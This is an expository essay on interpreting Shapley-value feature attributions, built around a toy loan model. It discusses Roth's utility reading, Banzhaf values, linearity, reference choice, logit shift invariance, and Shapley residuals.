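| f(2) | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.3 (Ben) | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 (Ann) | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8 |

Ann ranks B above A, and Ben ranks A above B. The order changes at f(2) = 0.4, so a fairly mild dislike of relying on partners reverses it. C's lead over B is 2 for everybody, because that is what C is worth alone. C also outranks A for anyone who thinks a role in a partnership is at least as good as a null position. The claim that C's lead over B is eight times B's lead over A is much less robust. The ratio is sixteen at f(2) = 0.45, and below 0.4 B has no lead.

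The first and last rows of the table are familiar methods of attribution. If f(r) is 0 for every r above 1, a player's score is what it is worth alone. If f(r) is always 1, the score is the sum of all interactions that include the player, which is how much the worth of the whole group falls when that player leaves. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), who score parts of language model prompts in *llmSHAP*, describe this second method as leave-one-out attribution. In their example, two players are worth 1 together and nothing apart, and each gets a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2. In Roth's terms, leave-one-out scores are the utilities of an extreme optimist, who expects to get the whole of every joint product. In a unanimity game, the values of the r members add up to 1 only if f(r) = 1/r, so Ann's attitude is the only one in the family that satisfies efficiency.

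### The Banzhaf value

The best-known alternative to the Shapley value is the Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power. It also averages a player's marginal contributions, but it gives equal weight to each of the 2^(n−1) coalitions that the player could join in a game with n players. This is the same as assuming that each other player is present independently with probability 1/2. In a unanimity game with r members, a member contributes 1 if the other r − 1 members are all present and 0 otherwise. They are all present with probability 1/2^(r−1), so the Banzhaf value belongs to the family, with f(r) = 1/2^(r−1).

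Van den Brink and Rusinowska describe the Banzhaf value as the utility of someone who is averse to strategic risk and neutral to ordinary risk. The aversion appears only in games with three or more members, because f(1) and f(2) are the same as Ann's. This is why the two values agree exactly on the loan model. With three members the Banzhaf rate is 1/4 against Ann's 1/3, with four it is 1/8 against 1/4, and with ten it is about 0.002 against 0.1. In any three-player game, the two values also agree on the order of the scores and on every difference between them, because only the three-way interaction can make the values differ, and it shifts every score by the same amount.

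With four features, the Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank features differently. Suppose a model has one feature that adds 0.3 by itself and three others that add 1 when all three are present and nothing otherwise. The first feature scores 0.3 under both values, while each of the other three scores 0.33 under the Shapley value and 0.25 under the Banzhaf value. According to Ertemel, Roth obtained the Banzhaf value from different assumptions about the players' bargaining ability. A low f(r) can therefore represent a player who bargains poorly or one who is averse to risk, and neither describes a feature of a loan application.

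### Roles with equal values and unequal risks

Kargin measures strategic risk by the standard deviation of a player's marginal contribution, which describes the player's role in the game, whereas the function f describes a person. In one of Kargin's examples, three players all have a Shapley value of 20. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 3 and 6. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 24, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 18, and all three are worth 60. Player 1 adds nothing when arriving first and 42 when arriving last, while player 3 adds 6 and 36. Either of them adds 15 or 21 when arriving second. Player 1's contributions are more spread out, so the standard deviation is 17.3 for player 1 and 12.4 for player 3. For player 2 it is 15.2.

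Ann is indifferent among the three roles. Someone with f(2) = 0.4 and f(3) = 0.25 values them at 15.9, 16.5 and 17.1, and so prefers player 3's role, which has the smallest spread. An evaluator whose utility is the Banzhaf value is averse to strategic risk but still values each role at 19.5, because these players differ only in what they are worth alone and in pairs.

In the loan model, B and C both have a standard deviation of 1.25. Kargin proves that the two players of a two-player game always have the same standard deviation, however different their values, because one loses whatever the other gains from the order of arrival. A adds 1 whoever is present, so the variation in the loan game comes only from B and C. Ben therefore scores both of them 0.5 lower than Ann does. This is 15 per cent of Ann's score for C and 40 per cent of her score for B, which is why B, not C, changes places.

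Kargin also wanted to use the measure to check how reliable Shapley scores are, and tried it on Gefeller and Land's study of heart attacks. Among people who don't smoke and have normal levels of three types of cholesterol (LDL, VLDL and HDL), the incidence of heart attacks is 77 per cent lower than in the population as a whole. The Shapley value divides this reduction among the four factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Standard deviation | Ratio |
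|---|---|---|---|
| LDL cholesterol | 0.405 | 0.118 | 3.4 |
| Smoking | 0.211 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| VLDL cholesterol | 0.08 | 0.056 | 1.4 |
| HDL cholesterol | 0.074 | 0.057 | 1.3 |

Kargin concludes that only LDL and smoking are significant at the 5 per cent level. Smoking passes only if the test is one-sided, since a two-sided test needs a ratio of 1.96. A more basic problem with calling this significance is that Kargin's spread measures how far a player's contribution depends on who else is present, whereas a significance test is used to judge whether chance variation in the data could have produced a result. The spread would be the same if epidemiologists knew every incidence rate exactly. It is also different from the error that arises when software estimates scores from a sample of coalitions. B in the loan model has a ratio of 1 and would fail the test, although we know the model's formula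 and can see that removing B lowers the applicant's log-odds by 2.5.

When people bargain, that dependence is a real risk to them. In the bargaining models that Kargin cites, a player's payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoff and the marginal contribution to the coalition that happens to form. A predictive model computes its output once, with all the features present, so no coalition forms by chance.

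### Whose utility a feature's score is

The obvious objection to treating a feature's score as a utility is that features have no preferences. A long credit history cannot bargain for a larger share of 2.5 units of log-odds, and would not receive it. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) warn in *Beyond Shapley Values* that several core concepts of cooperative game theory may be irrelevant or misleading for interpreting a model, though they agree that the analogy between players and features looks intuitive.

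Roth's framework has an answer, since the preferences belong to the evaluator who ranks the roles. As Ertemel points out, they need not describe the players' own beliefs or bargaining. But this leaves open what Ann would get if she held the credit history's role. Ertemel acknowledges that anyone eliciting such preferences in an experiment would first have to specify what holding a position entails and what determines its payoff. This is clear enough in a game about money, but for features we have to specify it ourselves.

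Suppose the bank buys the three facts about each applicant from three suppliers whose connections sometimes fail. Ann can pay to make one connection reliable. She is thinking of applicants like this one, who will repay, so every extra unit of log-odds is good for the bank, and we can assume she values all units equally. Making B's connection reliable adds 2.5 if C's connection works and nothing if it doesn't. If every other connection works independently with probability p, the other features in an interaction of r features are all available with probability p^(r−1). So f(r) = p^(r−1), and different values of p give the methods already described.

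- If p is 1, the scores are the leave-one-out scores.
- If p is 1/2, they are the Banzhaf values.
- If p is 0.3, B and C get Ben's scores.
- If Ann has no idea how reliable the connections are, and treats every p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average of p^(r−1) is 1/r and the scores are the Shapley values.

*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) describes semivalues, a large family of values that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Each semivalue is defined by a set of non-negative weights, one for every size of coalition that a player might join.

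In this story f is a belief about which other features will be available, rather than an attitude to bargaining. Neutrality to strategic risk then means that Ann knows nothing about p, which may or may not be true of a particular bank. It is hard to see how it could be true of a bank that already has an applicant's complete file, since p is then 1 and the bank would lose 2.5 without B. The evaluator's preferences can therefore give a feature's score a meaning only once someone has described the situation, and that situation may call for scores other than Shapley's.

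### What linearity is for

Linearity in Roth's derivation comes from combining von Neumann and Morgenstern's last axiom, independence, with neutrality to ordinary risk. Independence concerns mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, and it is the reason the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes. Neutrality to ordinary risk makes Ann indifferent between a lottery over her positions in two games and her position in the single game whose worths are the averages of theirs. Linearity follows, because her score in the averaged game must then be the average of her scores in the two games.

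Ertemel constructs an evaluator who satisfies independence but violates linearity. This evaluator starts from the Shapley value and adds a bonus of ab/(a + b) to any position that has positive worth a of its own and a positive interaction b with one particular partner. C has worth 2 of its own and an interaction worth 2.5 with B, so its bonus is 5/4.5, or 1.11, and its score is 4.36. This game is the average of two others, one containing only C's own worth, doubled to 4, and one containing only the interaction, doubled to 5. C's role scores 4 in the first and 2.5 in the second, with no bonus in either, so a lottery with equal chances of each is worth 3.25. The evaluator therefore prefers the averaged game to the lottery, which violates linearity. But this evaluator ranks all lotteries by their expected scores, so a person can reject linearity without breaking any axiom of expected utility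 theory.

When the players are features, linearity matters if an analysis combines games. Naudot and colleagues write that it "has no operational role" in their work because they never form linear combinations of games, and they test their methods only against efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. Yet their definition of a coalition's worth involves such a combination. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the definition allows several outputs per coalition and averages the numbers derived from them. Choosing one output for every coalition gives a game, and the averaged worths are the average of several such games. Linearity guarantees that the scores for the averaged game equal the average of the scores for the separate games. Analysts also rely on linearity when they average a model's output over many reference inputs, and when they explain a model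 that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

Linearity also makes B and C split their interaction equally in the loan model. Symmetry alone doesn't, because B and C are not interchangeable in the full model. Linearity lets us score the interaction as a separate game, where they are. Without linearity, we could instead share each interaction in proportion to what its members are worth alone, and equally if they are all worth nothing alone. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. It gives A 1, B 0 and C 4.5, which puts A ahead of B. But applying it separately to the three terms of the model's formula and adding the results gives 1, 1.25 and 3.25, so the explanation would depend on whether the analyst scored the model whole or term by term.

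Some people are willing to give up linearity. Il Idrissi and colleagues discuss a model that adds two independent features and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. The worth of a set of features is the share of the output's variance that they explain. With a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley values are 0.34, 0.5 and 0.16, so the feature that the model ignores gets 16 per cent of the credit. A rule called proportional marginal effects, which is not linear, gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it is better for finding features that a model does not use. However, the analyst could get the same zero from the Shapley value by changing the game. If the values filled in for absent features didn't depend on the known ones, the third feature would be a null player. The analyst therefore has good reason to think about the game before giving up linearity.

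### A fair share or a preferred role

Most attribution researchers interpret the Shapley value differently from Roth. Naudot and colleagues present the axioms mainly as conditions on a fair division of the gain. Kargin distinguishes between using the Shapley value to compute a fair allocation and using it to evaluate the prospect of playing a game.

Read as a division, the loan applicant's scores split 5.5 units of log-odds into 59 per cent for C, 23 per cent for B and 18 per cent for A. We can interpret the ratios between these shares without a lottery, since C's share is 2.6 times B's in the same way that one heir's share of an estate can be 2.6 times another's. Comparisons between games are harder to interpret. An heir who receives a fair third of a small estate has less than one who receives a fair tenth of a huge one, but we can't tell from the fairness of the two divisions which heir's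 position people would prefer, which is the question Roth's reading was designed to address.

The objection that features have no preferences also applies to fairness, since nobody wrongs a feature by scoring it too low. The reason for dividing fairly has to come from the people who read the scores, and Il Idrissi and colleagues doubt that the axioms provide one. They stress that the axioms govern only how an analyst turns the worths of coalitions into scores, not how the analyst chooses the worths. In their view, the characterization of the Shapley value does little to justify its use in interpretability, and the one property that matters is efficiency, because it ties the scores to the output the analyst set out to explain.

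Efficiency alone does not determine how an interaction is shared. In the loan model, B could receive any part of its 2.5 interaction with C, including none or all of it, and the scores would still add up to 5.5. A outranks B if B receives less than 40 per cent of the interaction, and B outranks even C if it receives more than 90 per cent. Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, study values that keep efficiency and linearity but treat players unequally. Ertemel derives the weighted Shapley values, which share each interaction according to weights and priorities, from the preferences of an evaluator who considers some roles stronger than others.

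There can be good reasons for an unequal split. Il Idrissi and colleagues mention a proposal to replace the uniform average over orders with one that respects a known causal structure among the features. Suppose the bank believes that a credit history has to exist before it can be clean, and so counts only the orders in which B joins before C. Then B adds nothing in any order and C always adds 4.5. This decision determines whether the credit history matters more than the steady job, but readers can't see it in the bar chart.

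Any rule that assigns a number to every position can be read as an expected utility function, because somebody could rank lotteries over positions by the average of those numbers. So to justify a set of scores as a utility, the analyst also has to show that the people who will use the scores have the corresponding preferences, or at least should have them. For Shapley scores, this means neutrality to both kinds of risk, in a situation where holding a feature's role means something.

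### Choosing the reference by the user's preferences

A user of an explanation usually has preferences, but they concern what to do next. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) builds these preferences into the calculation. The user has a set of possible actions and outcomes, a utility for each action-outcome pair, and beliefs about how likely the outcomes are. An explanation is useful if it helps the user choose a good action. Watson keeps the Shapley formula unchanged and uses the user's beliefs and utilities to select the reference inputs.

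The procedure starts with several candidate reference groups, such as successful applicants of the user's own age. For each group, it computes Shapley values, updates the user's beliefs with them and finds the action with the highest expected utility. It then selects the group whose best action has the highest expected utility. Watson adds this requirement to the usual axioms and calls it rationality.

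One of Watson's examples is a loan applicant called Ruth. A model trained on German credit data gives her a 0.73 probability of success, below the 0.74 she needs. The average in the data is 0.70, so Shapley values computed against the whole data set explain why Ruth did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why the bank refused her. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. On the log-odds scale, the duration of her loan scores −0.115 and its amount scores +0.061. Ruth would rather change the terms of the loan than save more, so she now knows that she should ask for a shorter one. Her age scores even lower, at −0.168, but she can't act on that.

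In another example, two patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical measurements, and a model predicts that both patients' diabetes will progress badly. Bert would much rather cut fat, and Ernie would rather cut carbohydrates. Watson assumes that the low-fat diet is slightly better for losing weight and that the low-carbohydrate diet also lowers blood pressure. With the reference group that suits Bert, body mass index scores 94.9 and blood pressure 29.2. With Ernie's, body mass index scores 42.6 and blood pressure 66.9. The order of the two main features is reversed, even though the model and the patients' measurements are the same.

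Watson anticipates the objection that users will search for a reference group that confirms what they hope, and gives three replies. The group a user wants may contain nobody. If it contains only a few people, the estimates will be unstable, and proper statistical tests will show this. Because different people will favor different groups, everyone has to state which one they used.

The last reply is the most convincing, but the selection rule itself encourages the bias. In another of Watson's examples, COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, has placed a young Black defendant in its highest risk group, and the defendant is deciding whether to sue its makers. Suing has a utility of 5 if the tool is racially biased and −1 if it isn't, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. If he believes with probability p that the tool is biased, suing has an expected utility of 6p − 1. Suppose one reference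 group leads him to a p of 0.6 and another to a p of 0.8. The expected utilities are 2.6 and 3.8, so the rule selects the second group whether or not the tool is biased. Watson prefers the new scores in this case because they make bias look more probable. A rule for choosing evidence should measure how much the evidence is likely to improve the defendant's decision, and an explanation that wrongly persuaded him to sue would make that decision worse.

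Watson and Roth both connect Shapley values with expected utility, but they assign utilities to different things. Roth's evaluator ranks the roles in a game, and the Shapley values are the utilities of those roles. Watson's user ranks actions and their consequences, and has no preference about being one feature rather than another. The user's preferences determine which game the method scores, but they don't give a meaning to one score in that game being twice another. The scores still split each pairwise interaction equally between the two features, whatever the user's attitude to risk.

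## Whether the freedom of scale changes the scores

Ann's utility for positions equals the Shapley value only on the scale that Roth chose. Analysts can also rewrite a game or a model in ways that seem to change nothing, such as moving each player's starting point or shifting all of a classifier's outputs together. Some of these rewrites don't affect the scores, but others change which feature ranks first.

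### The zero and the unit

Suppose we replace every Shapley value φ with aφ + b, where a is positive. A null player's score becomes b, so the null player axiom requires b = 0. The scores then add up to a times the total that efficiency requires, so a must be 1. The two axioms together therefore select one member of the equivalence class. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) describes efficiency as "a sort of normalization" that gives the scores an upper bound. Efficiency fixes the sum of the scores but doesn't bound any single score, since 10 and −9 add up to 1.

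Adding the same constant to every score would preserve their order and differences but could change their ranking by absolute size. For example, if two features score 3 and −2 and we subtract 1 from each, the scores become 2 and −3. The first feature still leads by 5, but the second now has the larger absolute score. The sum also falls from 1 to −1, so the scores no longer account for the output. Ranking by absolute size, like calling a feature evidence for or against an outcome, therefore relies on a null feature having a score of exactly zero.

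Efficiency alone doesn't determine that zero. *Games with Identical Shapley Values* (Béal, Manea and colleagues, 2018) discusses rules that combine the Shapley value with equal division, which gives every player the same share of the total. In the loan model, an equal mix of the two gives A 1.42, B 1.54 and C 2.54. These scores still add up to 5.5 and keep C's lead over B at eight times B's lead over A, but the ratio of C to A falls from 3.25 to 1.79. Only the null player axiom excludes this rule, which would give a score of 0.69 to an added fourth feature that the model ignores.

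The unit of the output remains a matter of convention. Log-odds usually use natural logarithms, but with logarithms to base 2 the loan scores would be 1.44, 1.80 and 4.69. The ratios stay the same, so C still scores 2.6 times as much as B. Housman (2001), in *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games*, compares multiplying a game by a positive constant to stating the same problem in francs instead of dollars. Adding a constant to the model's output doesn't change the scores, because it shifts the worth of every coalition, including the empty one, by the same amount and so cancels out of every marginal contribution.

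The analyst also chooses which outcome to explain. The log-odds of default are the log-odds of repayment with the sign reversed, so explaining default instead of repayment changes the scores to −1, −1.25 and −3.25. This reverses the order of the features but preserves their order by absolute size, whereas adding a constant preserves the order of the features but can change their order by absolute size. Multiplying by −1 is not a positive affine transformation, and someone who hopes for default has different preferences from someone who hopes for repayment.

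Features have their own units. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list "affine scale invariance" among the desirable properties of an attribution method, which means that a temperature should get the same score whether the model receives it in Celsius or in Fahrenheit. Shapley scores have this property if the analyst converts the reference input too. Sarpong and Commey note that many implementations of gradient methods use a reference input of all zeros, which is easy to forget to convert. If a model's output is 0.1 times the temperature in Celsius, a reading of 20 °C scores 2 against a reference of 0 °C but 3.8 against 0 °F, which is about −18 °C.

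### A separate zero for every player

Game theorists call two games strategically equivalent if one results from the other by a common rescaling and a separate constant for each player:

$$v'(S)=a\,v(S)+\sum_{i\in S} b_i,\qquad a>0.$$

By linearity, player i's score becomes aφ_i + b_i. Each player's score moves by a different amount, so the order of the players can change. For example, adding 1 to the value of every coalition that contains A raises A's score in the loan game to 2 and puts A above B.

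In cost sharing, this can be just a change in accounting. Housman interprets a coalition's worth as the amount its members save by cooperating instead of working alone. Suppose the players in the loan game are firms, and A could earn 1 alone and C could earn 2. If we count everything the firms earn, A, B and C get the familiar scores of 1, 1.25 and 3.25. If we count only the gains from cooperation, we subtract 1 from the worth of every coalition with A and 2 from every coalition with C, and the scores become 0, 1.25 and 1.25. C's lead over B disappears, although the deal is the same and C still ends up with 3.25, made up of the 2 it could earn alone and a gain of 1.25.

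Housman calls a rule formulation independent if it gives matching answers to strategically equivalent problems. When some coalitions' worths are unknown, this property can conflict with the requirement that players never receive less when their marginal contributions rise. Housman argues that formulation independence should take priority.

Some comparisons give the same result in both sets of accounts. The interaction between B and C is 2.5 in each, because the extra constants affect only what players are worth alone. Changes in a player's score are also the same in both. If B's contribution disappears, C's score falls by 1.25, from 3.25 to 2 in one set and from 1.25 to 0 in the other.

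Hart describes a related division among values for games without transferable utility. Most of them allow each player's payoffs to be rescaled independently, but a class of egalitarian solutions allows only a common rescaling and suits cases where the ratios between the players' utility scales are known. Transferable utility gives all the players a common unit but still allows each player's payoffs to be measured from a different starting point. Ann's preferences fix the starting point too, because she prefers a role that comes with an extra 1 to the same role without it. Strategically equivalent games therefore offer her different positions, and the order of the players in each game is meaningful.

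For a predictive model, adding 1 to the value of every coalition that contains A amounts to adding a term 1·A to the formula. The result is a different model, which gives the applicant log-odds of 6.5 instead of 5.5, so there is no reason to expect the same scores.

There are exceptions when the reader already knows one of the features, because the analyst can then measure the output relative to that feature. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature as today's temperature, plus 3 degrees if a warm wind is blowing. Today is 20 °C with a warm wind, and the reference day is 10 °C without one. Today's temperature scores 10 and the wind scores 3. If the model forecasts the change in temperature instead, today's temperature scores 0 and the wind still scores 3. Anyone who knows today's temperature can convert one forecast into the other. The scores differ because the first set explains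 why tomorrow will be 23 °C instead of 10 °C, while the second explains why tomorrow will be warmer than today.

### Adding the same function to every logit

A classifier that chooses among several answers usually computes one number for each answer, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Language models do the same, with one logit for each possible next word or word fragment. Adding t to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^t, so the probabilities stay the same. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how language model agents choose tools, proves the converse, that two sets of logits giving the same probabilities differ by the same constant for every answer.

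This constant can differ for each input. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes a numerical check on a final layer that turns a hidden state, the list of numbers a network has computed so far, into logits for 10 classes. The check used 1,000 random hidden states and 100 rewritten versions of the layer, each with a shift that depended on the hidden state. No probability changed by more than 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

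We can write the loan model as a classifier with two logits, A + 2C + 2.5·B·C for "repays" and 0 for "defaults". The log-odds of repayment are the difference between them. Adding 2A to both logits leaves every applicant's probability of repaying unchanged, including this applicant's 0.996. The scores are as follows.

| Output explained | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Repays" logit | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
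| "Defaults" logit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Repays" logit with 2A added | 3 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| "Defaults" logit with 2A added | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Repays" minus "defaults", in both versions | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 |

On the "repays" logit, A's score rises from 1 to 3 and passes B's. Adding 2.5A instead would take it past C's as well. We can give the "repays" logit any scores we like, because we may add any function of the input to both logits. For example, subtracting A + 2C + 2.5·B·C from both makes the "repays" logit 0 for everyone, so all three features score 0 on it. The whole model is then in the "defaults" logit, with its sign reversed. If two models with the same probabilities count as equivalent, no comparison between features on a single logit is meaningful, not even the claim that a feature contributes nothing.

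Scores for the difference between two logits don't have this problem, because the added function cancels. By linearity, they equal the difference between the two logits' scores, so an analyst who has both sets can just subtract. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a model with several outputs, a rule must score each output separately to satisfy the Shapley axioms. The theorem settles how to score a single logit but does not give that logit a meaning of its own.

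Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) made the same argument about gradients, which measure how quickly an output responds to small changes in the input, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. They concluded that individual logits and their gradients, which much of the literature uses, are "meaningless on their own".

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this. They took VGG19, an image classifier, and added to every logit ten times the total activation in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, which left the classifier's outputs unchanged. They then ran Grad-CAM, a gradient method that produces a heatmap of the regions that matter. On the original network, the heatmap for "soccer ball" marked the ball. On the altered one, heatmaps computed from the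 logits marked the top left corner, both for the soccer ball and for a maze, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities didn't change. More training wouldn't remove the alteration, because the alteration doesn't affect the error that training reduces. Grad-CAM is not a Shapley method, but Lerma and Lucas expect methods based on finite differences to have the same weakness, and the loan model shows that Shapley scores do.

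If logits can be this arbitrary, it is surprising that heatmaps computed from them usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation starts from the fact that we can also read a logit as the logarithm of the joint probability of an input and its class, up to a constant. A classifier trained only to tell classes apart thus contains an implicit model of what typical inputs look like. In their experiments on small photographs, training that brought this implicit model closer to the real data made the gradients more structured and more explanatory, while training that moved it further away made them less so.

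In this view, the change in a single logit after deleting part of an image measures how much less typical of its class the image has become. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend judging deletion tests by the change in probability or accuracy. Marginal contributions on a single logit are changes of the same kind, so a feature can score highly because it makes the input more typical of every class, as A does after we add 2A to both logits, even if it doesn't help tell the classes apart.

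Papers differ in how they define the output being explained. Sarpong and Commey define it as the logit of the target class, and Sundararajan and Najmi define it as the "score" of a class. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that current methods generally don't distinguish clearly between explaining logits and explaining probabilities. In its tests, gradient methods and methods that integrate gradients located the relevant part of the input better when they explained logits. So the logits of a normally trained network can be useful in practice, but their usefulness depends on how training happened to set the shift, which can't be determined from the model's predictions.

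### Choosing a contrast when there are many classes

With more than two classes, there is more than one logit difference to explain. Suppose the bank adds a third outcome, "repays late", with a logit of 2A. A scores +1 for the difference between "repays" and "defaults" and −1 for the difference between "repays" and "repays late". Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither score. A steady job makes repayment on time more likely relative to default and less likely relative to late repayment.

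We can also subtract the average of the three logits from each of them. The scores for "repays" are then 0 for A, 0.83 for B and 2.17 for C. Shifting all three logits by the same amount doesn't change these scores either, but each score combines both contrasts, which cancel exactly for A.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, studied the problem in models that add up one curve per feature for each class. They defined a model's equivalence class as all the models obtained by adding the same function to the curves of every class. In a toy example with one feature and three classes, they drew six sets of curves. In one set every curve rises, in another every curve falls, and in a third they oscillate, yet all six sets give the same predictions.

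Their method uses two rules to choose one member of the class. A curve must rise wherever the average predicted probability of its class rises, and the curves must be as smooth as the first rule allows. Without the first rule, subtracting the average of the class curves, as we did above, would give the smoothest curves.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on data about nearly four million births in the United States in 2011, with 12 classes: survival, ten specific causes of death and all other causes. Such a model is usually plotted with each cause of death relative to survival. A common shift cannot alter these plots, but a medical expert still found them misleading. The curves for all the causes fell as birth weight rose, and the expert asked why the risk didn't differ more by cause. Survival becomes less likely at low birth weights, which pushes up every curve plotted relative to it.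 The new method replaced the model with an equivalent one, whose curves showed that the smallest babies are actually less likely to die in accidents. So even an invariant comparison may not be the one the reader has in mind.

Other analysts explain the logarithm of a class's probability, which a common shift doesn't affect either. Lerma and Lucas's companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), reports preliminary tests in which gradients of log-probabilities gave much the same results as gradients of probabilities, with few exceptions. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) avoids choosing a class. It gives each feature a set of proportions, one per class, calculated only from ratios between probabilities. In the two-class loan model, A scores 0.73 for "repays" and 0.27 for "defaults",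 whatever function we add to both logits. A feature that does nothing scores 0.5 and 0.5. Only these proportions satisfy a version of Shapley's axioms, but a bar chart can no longer show each feature as one bar.

### Different models with the same scores

Many situations can have the same set of scores. A model that computes A + 1.25B + 3.25C, for example, has no interactions, so each feature's score is its coefficient. These scores match those of the loan model.

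| Coalition | Loan model | Additive model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| C | 2 | 3.25 | −1.25 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.25 | −1.25 |
| A, C | 3 | 4.25 | −1.25 |
| B, C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

The difference is a game, worth −1.25 whenever exactly one of B and C is present and 0 otherwise. All its players score zero because A is null, B and C are interchangeable, and the three players together are worth 0. Béal and colleagues call a game "dog eat dog" if a coalition creates value only when it contains exactly one member of some group. We can add any multiple of this game to any other game without changing the scores.

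Kleinberg and Weiss showed in *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* (1985) that two games have the same Shapley values exactly when their difference is a game in which every player scores zero. With the worth of the empty coalition set to 0, a game with n players consists of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, and the scores fix only n combinations of them. This leaves 2ⁿ − 1 − n independent directions in which the game can change while the scores stay the same. There are four such directions with three features and 1,048,555 with twenty. There is one dog eat dog game for every group of two or more players, and Béal and colleagues show that every change that preserves the scores is a combination of these games.

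Models with the same scores can still behave very differently. A third model computes A + 4.25B + 6.25C − 6·B·C, which is the additive model plus three times the dog eat dog game for B and C. Its scores are again 1, 1.25 and 3.25. The following table shows how much the log-odds fall when we remove one of the applicant's features.

| Model | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
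| Additive model | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Third model | 1 | −1.75 | 0.25 |

Removing C lowers the log-odds by 4.5 in the loan model, by 3.25 in the additive model and by almost nothing in the third. In the third model, removing B even raises the log-odds by 1.75, although B has a positive score. The three bar charts are identical, so a reader can't tell from them which feature's removal would lower the log-odds most.

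This doesn't contradict Roth's theorem. Ann is indifferent between C's roles in the three models, as the scores imply. Ben values a two-member partnership at 0.3 for each member, so to him C's role is worth 2.75 in the loan model, 3.25 in the additive model and 4.45 in the third.

Features that need each other can also get the same scores as features that duplicate each other. In a unanimity game with two members, each scores 1/2, and removing either one reduces the value from 1 to 0. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) considers a game whose players are two AI models that always respond identically, so the value is 1 with either model or both. Each again scores 1/2, but removing one leaves the value at 1.

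*Shapley Residuals*, by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, gives an example in which the hidden difference is discrimination. An admissions rule computes g + d − 2dg and admits applicants with a positive result. Here g is gender, 1 for women and −1 for men, and d is the department, 1 or −1. A woman who applies to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man gets 2 and is admitted. If both variables average zero in the data, the woman's gender and department both score 0. Her gender adds 1 when the department is unknown and subtracts 1 when it is known, and the Shapley value averages the two.

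### Measuring what the scores leave out

Kumar and colleagues developed the Shapley residual to warn of such cases. In an additive game, a player contributes the same amount to every coalition, so a single number describes the player completely. In other games, a player's contribution can vary between coalitions, and the residual measures how far a single number falls short of describing it.

The residual for a feature B is computed on a cube whose corners are the coalitions and whose edges connect coalitions that differ by one feature. Each edge where B joins is labelled with B's marginal contribution, and every other edge is labelled 0. The best-fitting game is the one whose changes along the edges are closest to these labels in least squares, and the residual is the list of errors that remain on the edges. Stern and Tettenhorst proved in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a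 cooperative game* (2017) that the worth of all the features together in this game is exactly B's Shapley value. The residual is zero on every edge if and only if B contributes the same amount to every coalition.

In the loan model, A always adds 1, so its residual is zero. B adds 0 without C and 2.5 with it. The best-fitting game for B assigns B's score, 1.25, to all the players together and misses by 0.625 on every edge where B or C joins. C's errors have the same size and the opposite signs, so B's and C's errors cancel, which means that B and C interact only with each other.

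Kumar and colleagues scale residuals to make them easier to compare. We can divide the size of each residual by the size of the feature's marginal contributions, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. This gives 0 for A, 0.25 for C and 0.5 for B. C's score comes mostly from C alone, while B's comes entirely from the interaction. All three residuals are zero for the additive model, so they distinguish it from the loan model.

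Kumar and colleagues also tested the method on a small decision tree that predicts from the light level and the hour whether an office is occupied. At ten o'clock with a light reading of 320, the tree gives a probability of 0.01. The average prediction is 0.24. Knowing only the light reading raises it to 0.40, and knowing only the hour raises it to 0.25. Light therefore adds 0.16 when it comes first and subtracts 0.24 when the hour is already known, so its score is the average, −0.04. The large residual shows that this score combines two opposite effects. Someone who saw only the score on the chart would dismiss light as unimportant.

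The method needs the worth of every coalition, so Kumar and colleagues put its practical limit at 20 to 30 features. They also caution that people may misunderstand residuals, just as people misunderstand Shapley values, and note that nobody had yet tested whether residuals help people make better decisions.

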